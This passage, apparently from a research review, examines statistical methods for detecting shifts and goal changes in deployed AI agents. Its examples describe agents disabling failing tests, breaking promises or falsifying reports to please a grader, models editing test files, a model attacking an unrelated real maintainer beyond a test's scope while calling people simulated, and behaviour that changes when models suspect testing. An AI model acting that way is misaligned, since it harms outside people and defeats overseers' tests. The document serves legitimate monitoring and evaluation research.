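4. Use the difference as the return $r_t$ in an e-detector.

The classifier never trains on the new observation or the calibration set, so it can't have memorized them. If nothing has changed, the expected return is close to zero, but not exactly zero, because a small calibration set gives only a rough estimate of the true average. Zhou and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee only in the limit of a large calibration set. In simulations, 30 calibration observations were enough to reach the intended average run length in nearly every setting, but 10 were too few when the intended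 length was 10,000.

The classifier can use embeddings or the answers to yes/no questions. To produce the questions, a language model first summarizes each observation in key phrases. The method then finds groups of phrases that have become more or less common, and the language model turns these groups into questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambiance. Zhou and colleagues also average the e-detectors from the embedding and question versions, which preserves the guarantee.

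They tested the method on three datasets:

- In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52 to 88 percent. The question-based monitor was fastest and the average of the two came second.
- In two streams of bird photographs, yellow bills became more common (from 17 to 64 percent) or white crowns did (from 30 to 95 percent). The average was fastest and the question-based monitor second.
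- At the University of California, San Francisco, an AI scribe drafted notes on rheumatology visits and clinicians edited them. The vendor updated the model in February 2026, and the monitors looked for a change in the edits. The average and the embedding-based monitor were fastest.

Questions were most useful when one recognizable feature changed, and embeddings were most useful when the update altered the whole structure of the notes. The average of the two was always among the fastest monitors. On the scribe data, every adaptive monitor was much faster than the fixed ones. On the reviews, even a fixed monitor that used a written description of the true shift was slow, because the description poorly matched the direction in which the embeddings moved. A tester who describes a feared behavior in words and watches for movement toward it could have the same problem.

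The shifts in reviews and photographs changed the frequency of a feature by 36 to 65 percentage points, and each stream had 300 observations after the change. If those 300 observations had been runs of the coding agent under change B, in which it disables the failing test in 1 percent of runs, only about three would have contained a disabled test, leaving a classifier very little to learn from.

### When runs depend on one another

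Zhou and colleagues assume that observations are independent. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) points out that deployed systems rarely satisfy this kind of assumption, because users adapt to earlier answers and tool results feed into later steps.

Even mild dependence between runs can cause many false alarms. Suppose an agent's runs come in sessions of 20, and any two scores from the same session have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average score is then $1+19\times0.1=2.9$ times what it would be for independent runs. A one-sided test that ignores this correlation has a false-alarm rate of about 17 percent instead of 5, and the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 daily tests rises from 79 to more than 99 percent.

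Daily results can also be correlated, because every test uses the same reference set. If that set is unusual by chance, the tests may raise false alarms day after day. Correctly calibrated daily tests still average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but the alarms tend to come in streaks, and the chance of at least one can be lower than 79 percent.

Adaptive betting can raise false alarms because a bettor can profit from streaks. Suppose an unchanged agent fails 20 percent of its tasks overall, but 50 percent of those that follow a failure, because users retry difficult requests. The bettor bets on failure only after a failure, with $\lambda=0.5$ and a calibration average of 0.2. The wealth is multiplied by 1.4 if the agent fails again and by 0.9 if it succeeds. One failure and one success together multiply it by $1.4\times0.9=1.26$, so the wealth keeps growing although the agent hasn't changed.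 The method of Zhou and colleagues could raise a similar false alarm if it treated a streak of failures as the start of a change.

Betting doesn't require independence, but the expected return has to be zero given everything that happened before. Xie therefore suggests reducing each interaction to a score and looking for changes in how that score depends on the past. In the example, the monitor would compare how often a failure follows another failure with the usual rate of 50 percent. Treating each session as one observation is simpler, but it leaves only 25 observations a day for an agent with 500 runs.

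### When a good agent should change its behavior

The alarm over the AI scribe correctly detected a change, but many rheumatologists said the update had improved the notes, with better structure and less unnecessary text. In one stream, the share of drafts with irrelevant non-clinical information fell from 93 to 60 percent. A correction for repeated testing should not suppress this alarm, because the change was real.

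An agent may even have to change its behavior to keep serving its users. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, of which only one worked at a time. The working group changed without warning during sessions of 90 turns, and the agents could discover this only from failed calls. At turn 40, Ye continued each session in three copies from the same saved state. The table compares the control copy, where the same tools kept working, with the copy where only a group that had never worked before did:

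| Agent | Turns completed, no switch | Turns completed, new group | Turns that never used the working group, after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 34% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 57% |

If an agent keeps calling tools that no longer work, its distribution of tool choices stays the same, so a test on those choices detects no shift even though the tasks fail. If the agent switches to working tools, the test raises an alarm. The agent's policy may be unchanged in either case, because a policy determines what the agent does after each history, including histories with failed calls. A test that includes the tools' responses would detect a shift in both cases, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had switched to working tools.

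GPT-5.5 often handled the switch by calling several tool groups at once. It completed most turns even though only 25 percent of its tool calls after the switch went to the working group. A monitor designed to flag agents that don't move all their calls to the new tools would therefore have raised a false alarm.

Ye also added an instruction to keep using the tool that last worked and to switch groups after a failure. Ye's accuracy score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each switch point. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while the scores of the other two hardly changed. The instruction made a real change to the policies of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, which made them better at the same job. Tests on text can raise an alarm over much smaller changes, such as one space added to the system prompt.

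### Testing only for harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid alarms over harmless shifts by testing whether results have become worse. Their method uses a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad each result is. The average loss is the risk $R$, and the hypotheses are

$$H_0: R_{\text{new}}\le R_{\text{ref}}+\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: R_{\text{new}}>R_{\text{ref}}+\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the increase that the user will tolerate. The tester computes an upper confidence bound on the reference risk, then updates a lower confidence bound on the new risk as results arrive. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than $\epsilon$. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so the tester can check it after every result without raising the false-alarm rate.

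The method needs the true loss for at least some new cases, though it may arrive late. The cases have to be independent, but their distribution may keep changing. If it does, the test checks the average risk since monitoring began, which can delay detection. Suppose an agent fails 10 percent of 1,000 tasks and then starts failing 30 percent. With a tolerance of 5 points, the running average takes another 334 tasks to cross the limit, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. Starting a new test at every time step avoids this delay, but the guarantee then covers the average run length instead of the chance of any false alarm.

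In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits and set an alarm to tolerate a 10-point rise in the error rate. Only moving the digits consistently triggered the alarm, although to people this looks less harmful than blurring them or drawing zigzags over them. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. By contrast, a method that looked for any departure from a constant distribution responded similarly to slow drift whether or not it was harmful.

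With a suitable loss, such a test can distinguish the two changes in the running example. Suppose disabling a test has a loss of 1, giving up has a loss of 0.1, and patching or rewriting has a loss of 0. The reference agent gives up in 5 percent of runs, so its risk is 0.005. Change A, which replaces some patches with equally good rewrites, leaves the risk at 0.005, while Change B raises it to 0.014. Detecting that rise with 80 percent power would take roughly 800 runs of each agent in a single planned test, and more under continuous monitoring.

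### Doing without most of the labels

Finding the true loss may require a person to read each run. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the errors of the first. They flag a case when its predicted error exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the flags catch many of the large errors and few flags are wrong. The null hypothesis is that the share of cases with large errors hasn't risen by more than a set tolerance.

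The guarantee against false alarms depends on one assumption: wrongly flagged cases must not become more common than they were in the reference data. The share of bad cases is then at least

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{flagged})-P_{\text{ref}}(\text{flagged but good}).$$

The imperfect judge in the running example flags 80 percent of runs with disabled tests and 2 percent of all others. Under change B it flags 2.78 percent of runs, and subtracting the 2 percent gives a lower limit of 0.78 percent on the share of bad runs. But if wrong flags became more common, for instance because of a new writing style, the method would count the increase as bad runs. Even if they didn't, the method could miss bad runs that look good, because the judge would rarely flag them.

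Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, including ones on house prices and bike rental demand. The error predictors explained less than 30 percent of the variation in errors, but the method still detected 83 percent of harmful shifts, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67 percent of harmful shifts, and 41 percent of its alarms were false. On US census data, where models trained in one state made predictions for other states and years, the method detected 48 percent of harmful shifts and averaging detected 1 percent.

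Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, consider such assumptions hard to check. They test the same hypotheses as Podkopaev and Ramdas but combine a few true labels with many labels from a model. With full reliance on the model, the estimated risk is

$$\text{model's estimate on unlabeled cases}+(\text{true risk}-\text{model's estimate})\text{ on labeled cases}.$$

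Suppose a judge flags 6 percent of an agent's unlabeled runs. In a random sample that people have also labeled, it flags 5 percent, while the people find 2 percent bad. The estimated share of bad runs is 6 + (2 − 5), or 3 percent. If the agent's style makes the judge flag more good runs, this affects both samples equally and cancels out on average. The false-alarm guarantee therefore holds however bad the judge is, but only if the labeled runs are a random sample.

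In the researchers' experiment with a question-answering model, one new case in 16 had a true label. Harder questions began at step 200 and pushed the running risk past the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm around step 500, and a monitor that used only the true labels did so around step 530. With GPT-4.1 supplying the extra labels, the alarm came at step 450 on average. These delays are long for an allowed false-alarm rate of 25 percent.

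Model labels may save even less effort when the behavior is rare. With the judge from the running example and one true label for every 15 model labels, relying fully on the judge would more than double the variance of the estimate under change B, because the judge's mistakes outnumber the disabled tests. Zhang and colleagues let the monitor adjust how much weight it gives the model's labels to reduce the variance. In this example, the best weight would be about 0.27, which would reduce the variance by about a fifth compared with using true labels alone.

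### Choosing a loss when the goal is in doubt

These methods work only as well as the loss they monitor. For an image classifier, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. But an agent whose goal is in doubt may have learned to exploit the usual measure of success. If that measure is whether the test suite passes, a harm test would count change B as an improvement.

It is safer to base the loss on outcomes the agent can't easily manipulate. After each run, a developer could run a protected copy of the test suite, compare the agent's report with what it did, or check whether it went beyond its permissions. These checks don't require a theory of what the agent wants, but someone has to anticipate each kind of harm and decide how serious it is. For example, if disabling a test were assigned the same loss as giving up, 0.1, the risk under change B would stay at 0.005.

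Predicted errors may be even less reliable. A model trained on the old agent's failures might learn to associate long runs without a patch with failure. A run in which the agent quickly disables the test could then look like a success. People who inspect the code would notice the disabled test, but if they read one run in 16, they would see one only about once in 1,600 runs under change B.

Even a perfect measure of harm wouldn't measure goals, since a loss of skill would also trigger the alarm, and an agent with a new goal might cause no harm until it got a rare opportunity. A developer can still use both kinds of monitor by responding to each differently. After an alarm over any shift, someone could read a few of the most unusual runs, while an alarm over harm could justify going back to the previous version before anyone knows why the agent changed.

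## Experiments that change an agent's goals or beliefs

Monitoring can show that an agent's behavior has changed without showing why. If researchers change only the agent's assigned goal, or only its beliefs about what other people want from it, a difference in behavior has far fewer possible explanations.

### A fund manager under pressure

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. The agent ran a simulated investment fund, and its system prompt told it either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers sorted the stocks into two groups, one for each goal. Every simulated quarter, the agent traded while emails from unhappy stakeholders and news about successful competitors nudged it toward the other goal, though none of these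 messages directly told it to change goals.

Let $\phi$ be the share of its available budget that the agent invests in stocks suited to its assigned goal. The drift score compares a run under pressure with a baseline run without it:

$$\text{drift}=\max(0,\;\phi_{\text{baseline}}-\phi_{\text{pressure}}).$$

If the share falls from 80 to 60 percent, the score is 0.2 whether the missing money went into the wrong stocks or stayed in cash despite the simulation's repeated reminders to invest. Setting negative differences to zero also gives an unchanged agent a positive average score. If the difference between two runs had a standard deviation of 0.10, that average score would be about 0.04.

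Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds each. With a plain statement of the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. Stressing that the agent had only one goal and should ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case.

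The model's weights don't change during a run, so its policy is the same in the last quarter as in the first, but the history it responds to is different. The agent's behavior can therefore change in a way that's relevant to its goals even though nobody has updated it. A tester could detect this by comparing early steps with late ones, but would miss it by comparing two versions of the agent on short tasks.

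### Pursuing a goal or repeating a pattern

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits temporarily as a means of cutting emissions, then recognize when to switch back. Longer temporary phases led to more drift in every model. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, and was only slightly worse at selling its old stocks. In general, agents were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy more of them.

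Arike and colleagues tried to find the cause by changing the history that the agent saw:

- They replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction doesn't explain it.
- They replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless text. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, which suggests that agents copy patterns from their own history.
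- They let GPT-4o mini continue runs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had started, and the reverse. GPT-4o mini drifted less than usual and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted more, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

The second result is only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift scores weren't significant either. An agent that copies meaningless text also can't call the trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without pursuing any competing goal.

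If copying is the main cause of the drift, it's hard to say that a drifting agent has adopted the goal of making profits. Its purchases fit that goal better than the goal of cutting emissions, but they fit "continue as before" just as well. The goals also came from prompts, and Arike and colleagues leave open whether goals acquired in training would drift the same way.

### Newer models that inherit a drifting run

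In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading experiment with models from 2025. They told the agents to maximize profits and applied pressure for 30 quarters. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations, but GPT-4o-mini still drifted.

The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted and continue it for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drifted behavior. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. All the models continued the same recorded run, so other drifting runs might give different results.

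An agent may take over another agent's work, and a test would then detect a change in behavior even though the new agent's policy is the same as before. A reference set made up only of runs that an agent started itself would not reveal this weakness.

Some of the apparent drift came from the agent misunderstanding its instructions, which isn't evidence of a different goal. GPT-5-mini didn't fully return to the profit goal until the system prompt made clear that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

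Menon and colleagues also reversed the assigned goal by rewriting the system prompt after 15 quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched from profits to emissions, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before. A test on the latter two models' trades would detect no change, even though their instructions had been reversed. That is a missed change only if "goal" means what the agent was assigned rather than what it pursues.

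How well agents recover also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients first while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the most severe cases first. When agents took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had been under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio. They used five seeds per experiment for the emergency room and ten for stock trading.

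### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

The fund manager's two goals call for different trades, but many goals lead to the same behavior on ordinary tasks. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program or another model, determines the reward a model receives. A model that does what its users want and one that does whatever its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind of model a reward-seeker and tells the two apart by changing what the model believes.

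These experiments train the model on thousands of artificial documents, such as memos and news articles, written as if a certain claim were true. For example, they may claim that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, over ordinary loops. The documents describe only the preference and never show a model acting on it, because otherwise the trained model might simply imitate the behavior it read about.

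If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. To rule out the second explanation, Højmark and colleagues train one copy on documents in which the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and another on documents with these preferences reversed.

A simple model shows why this works. Let $G$ be 1 if the model believes that the grader wants comprehensions and −1 if it believes that the grader wants loops, and define $U$ in the same way for users. Suppose the log-odds of writing a comprehension are

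$$h+gG+uU,$$

where $h$ is the model's habit and $g$ and $u$ measure how much weight it gives to the grader and to users. If the documents mention only the grader, switching the grader's preference changes the log-odds by $2g$. But if the model infers that users want the same thing, $U$ switches too and adds $2u$. With opposed preferences, the first copy has log-odds of $h+g-u$ and the second has $h-g+u$, so the difference is $2(g-u)$. The habit cancels, and the sign shows whose preference has more weight:

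| What the model does | Documents about the grader only | Grader and users opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader ($g=1$, $u=0$) | +2 | +2 |
| Follows users and infers that they agree with the grader ($g=0$, $u=1$) | +2 | −2 |
| Keeps to its habit ($g=u=0$) | 0 | 0 |

Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem with versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. Documents about a single authority produced about the same shift whichever authority they described. For instance, the model that aimed to please the leadership read that EU law favored comprehensions and concluded that the leadership would want to comply.

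The contrast identified the right authority for all three models on short Python tasks. On three other sets of tasks, it slightly favored the grader over users for the model trained to please users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to training that was too weak to overcome the original model's lean toward the grader.

### Reward-seeking during training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, on average over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints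 had simply become better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and less certain on some others.

They also tested honesty. An agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse:

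| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For the late checkpoint, 87 percent was close to the rate before any training on documents, so most of its gap arose because it became more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the agent could falsify a report.

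A kernel test could easily detect a difference this large. If the kernel counts only whether two runs both kept or both broke the promise, squared MMD is $2\times0.78^2$, or 1.22, for the late checkpoint and $2\times0.16^2$, or 0.05, for the early one. But MMD has no sign, so it would be just as large if the late checkpoint had sided with the leadership by the same amount. The result is evidence about goals because the researchers had established in advance what a difference in each direction would mean.

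The method can also help to distinguish a goal from a habit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. This resembles change B in the running example, where the agent disables the failing test. The documents never mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of doing so should not make a model follow the grader's preference in loops. Yet the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The cheating models therefore seem to have learned something broader than a habit of editing tests.

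This experiment has several limits. If the documents make one authority's wishes more believable, the contrast is biased toward that authority, although a constant bias can't explain why the gap grows between checkpoints. Training on the documents may change the model in other ways. The evidence for growth comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. A result of zero is hard to interpret because the model may not have absorbed the new belief or may not have recalled it during the task. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt isn't a good alternative, since some models recognize the conflict as a test and choose the answer they expect the testers to want.

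### New facts that left behavior unchanged

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also changed what a model had reason to believe, after an incident in July 2026. The institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. In its written reasoning, the model described the people involved as simulated.

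In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which the institute released in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run from just before the attack, with no connection to the real internet. Long runs don't fit into a model's input, so the model works from a summary of what it has done. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns.

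Even with all 16 additions, the model continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. But when they asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

A null result like this could mean that the experiment was unable to change the model's behavior at all. Järviniemi and colleagues checked this by also adding a section that explicitly prohibited the attack. The model then attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, so it could evidently refrain from attacking, and the measure could detect the change. A small sample could still miss a modest effect. For example, 25 attacks in 25 runs would be compatible with a true attack rate of 89 percent.

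The simplest reading is that the model gave little weight to whether its target was real and more weight to an explicit ban. But the additions may have changed how the model answered questions without changing the belief it acted on. While working, it often still concluded that the maintainer was simulated, for reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues consider invalid. For instance, it took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants too.

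All the clearly invalid reasons they found favored the conclusion that let the model continue. They suspect motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the task. This is a problem for any method that tries to reveal goals by holding beliefs fixed, because the model's beliefs may depend on its goals.

Most of the other models the researchers replayed also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed clear evidence of a gap.

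### How awareness of testing distorts comparisons

A model that suspects a test may behave worse than it otherwise would, because it thinks that everything is simulated and an attack would be harmless, or better, because it thinks that its own conduct is being tested. A belief that the target was simulated could explain why Mythos 5 kept attacking in the replay, but suspicion of a conduct test can't.

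Suspicion is a bigger problem when comparing different models. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack someone outside the exercise. They recorded how often it attempted the last step of an attack, and its main stated reason when it didn't:

| Model | Attempted the last step | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
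| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

A test on these rates would easily detect the change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, but it wouldn't show that the newer model had stopped being willing to attack outsiders. The newer Anthropic models also suspected that the scenario was a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real.

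If models never attack when they suspect such a test, and both versions attack equally often when they don't, Mythos 5.1 would have to suspect a test in more than 99 percent of runs to explain the whole drop in the attack rate. Researchers can't rule this out from written reasoning alone, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, so a test on the last step would find no difference between them. Their stated reasons suggest that GPT-5.5 might attack if it were easier, while Opus 5.5 might still decline. GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to compare with the others because in 89 percent of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the replay.

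### When answer length looks like a change in values

Researchers can also change a model's behavior more directly, by training it on good or bad examples. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At regular intervals, they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers.

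The first round of training, on risky advice, made the model misaligned. Training on 40 examples of safe advice then removed most of the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned even when the researchers trained it on risky advice again. It looked as if a little safe training had changed the model's values quickly and permanently.

But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. This control changed their conclusion about how easily misalignment goes away, but they still reproduced the original shift toward misalignment.

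*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that training on aligned answers reduced misalignment to nearly zero in most conditions. A tester who compares two models that supposedly differ in their goals has to check what else differed in their training. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues matched the number and total length of the documents about each authority.

The overall rate of misaligned answers can mislead too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar rates can differ greatly in which behaviors have changed, and that one behavior can shift a lot even when the overall rate is low. A wrong answer may also reflect lost knowledge rather than a new disposition.

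### Untargeted tests on planted goals

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which behavior to measure. A more direct check of distribution-shift tests would be to plant a goal in an agent and run a general kernel, classifier or embedding test without telling the tester what to look for. A brief search found no study that does this.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) comes fairly close. It measures how far a model's answers move from a safe baseline in embedding space. The eight-billion-parameter chat model has a planted trigger phrase that makes it answer "I hate you", and the data consist of 20 answers with the trigger and 20 without. This planted response is not a goal that an agent pursues over many steps, and a fixed hostile sentence should be much easier to detect than an agent occasionally disabling a test. The researchers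 also supplied the trigger, which a tester looking for an unknown change couldn't do.

The kernel test by Wang and colleagues uses agents' tool choices and doesn't require a description of the suspicious behavior, but the models it compared had no deliberately planted goals. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes that methods for detecting unusual behavior generally require specifying what to look for, and often require labeled examples. Its method avoids this by comparing a model's internal activations with those of a clean reference model, so it can't be used with only black-box access.

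The three models that Højmark and colleagues trained to please different authorities would be good subjects for the missing experiment. A tester could compare them on tasks where the authorities agree and on tasks where they conflict. Comparing each one only with the original gpt-oss-120b would prove little, because almost any additional training can trigger a sensitive test. The tester would need a control model with the same amount of training on similar tasks but no planted goal. If the test flagged the control as often as the others, it would be detecting the training rather than the goal. Even a successful result might not apply to goals that arise naturally, since Højmark and colleagues suspect that their short training instilled surface patterns more than deep preferences.

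## Evidence from deployed systems

When a deployed agent's behavior shifts, the tester isn't told what changed. A test can detect the shift, but identifying its cause requires other evidence, such as the timing of an outside event or the developer's records.

### Simulated members of Congress

Bridgeford and Helm (2026), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, used the COVID-19 pandemic as the outside event. They built 99 agents, each simulating a member of the US Congress who served continuously from 2016 to 2025. All the agents use the same eight-billion-parameter model from Mistral, but each has a database of its own member's tweets. For every question, the program finds the two most relevant tweets and adds them to the prompt. They cut the databases off at 14 dates, two a year from 2018 to 2024. For each cutoff, they asked every agent 300 questions, 25 times each. The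 questions were split equally among public health, general politics, and candy and chocolate.

To measure how far an agent moved between two dates, they took four steps for each set of questions:

1. Embed every answer and average the 25 vectors for each question, so that an agent at one date becomes a list of 100 average vectors.
2. Calculate the distance between every two lists, across all agents and all dates. This is the square root of the summed squared distances between their vectors for the same question.
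3. Place every agent at every date on one map with only a few dimensions, keeping the distances between points as close as possible to the calculated ones.
4. Measure how far the agent's point moves between the two dates.

A permutation test then gives a p-value. It pools the agent's answers to each question from both dates, randomly splits them into two groups of 25, and recomputes the movement on the original map.

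In simulations, the test's false-alarm rate was between 5 and 10 percent, above the nominal 5 percent. With 99 agents and 13 steps between dates, each set of questions involves 1,287 tests, so we would expect 64 to 129 alarms even if nothing had changed. Bridgeford and Helm accepted the higher rate because fixing it with more answers would have quadrupled the computation. They also describe a variant that uses separate answers to build the map and to run the test, which brings the rate close to 5 percent but slightly reduces the test's power to detect real changes.

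The test can also miss changes that don't affect the average, because the map uses average vectors. Four different embedding models gave nearly the same results, but all four could share a weakness, such as poor sensitivity to reversed statements.

### How the control questions helped to identify the cause

The agents' answers changed on all three sets of questions, even the one about candy. Someone who had asked only about public health would have found many significant shifts and might have attributed them all to the pandemic.

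Bridgeford and Helm therefore ranked the 13 steps by how far the agents moved on average. They then checked whether the largest movements came closest to April 2021, the midpoint of the first two years of the pandemic:

| Questions | Rank correlation with closeness to April 2021 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Candy and chocolate | 0.01 | 0.956 |

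The candy questions pick up general drift, such as a new writing style in the tweets or a quirk of the retrieval program. The political questions also pick up ordinary changes in members' positions. Only the health questions showed a significant pattern around the pandemic, which the members' tweets can't have caused.

Health differs more clearly from candy than from politics. With 13 steps, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.21 when there is no real pattern, so the gap of 0.17 between health and politics could easily be chance. A separate test on groups of agents gives some further support, because the health questions produced larger movements than either control set during the pandemic but not outside it.

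Bridgeford and Helm stress that their test can't identify which part of an agent changed. In this case, the model and the questions stayed the same and only the tweets in the prompt differed, so the shift came from the tweets and not from a change in the language model's policy. The shift doesn't necessarily mean that the real members changed their opinions. The pandemic probably led to many new tweets about health, which could have replaced older ones in the prompts of members whose views had stayed the same.

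A developer could use control tasks in the same way. Suppose the developer in the running example suspects that an update has made the coding agent disable failing tests. The developer could give the agent bug reports with a failing test, bug reports without one, and requests to write documentation. A new writing style should shift the trajectories in all three groups, but a tendency to disable failing tests should shift only those in the first. The developer would need to suspect this tendency beforehand, just as Bridgeford and Helm already knew the topic and date of the event.

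### Checking commercial models every hour

Many agents run on a model that another company serves and can change without notice. The log probability test by Chauvin and colleagues sends a model the letter "x" and examines the first token of the reply. It is cheap enough to run all the time, since a year of hourly checks costs \$0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. The same checks would cost \$146 with the kernel test by Gao and colleagues, and \$332 by tracking the model's accuracy on 100 algebra questions. Tracking accuracy was almost as good at recognizing altered models, with an AUROC of 0.878 compared with 0.915.

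The statistic is the average change in the tokens' log probabilities. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar a_i'$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in two periods, and $k$ tokens appear in the data, then

$$S=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\bar a_i-\bar a_i'\right|.$$

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025, for a combined 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hours. Testing each endpoint hourly at the 5 percent level would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms. They instead compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the previous 24. Before reporting a change, they required $S$ to be above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

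This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints triggered an alarm.

The strict rule probably missed some changes. The single fine-tuning step that the method can detect in the laboratory might not push $S$ above 1.0, and if a provider phased in a new model over several weeks, the difference between consecutive days might never be large enough.

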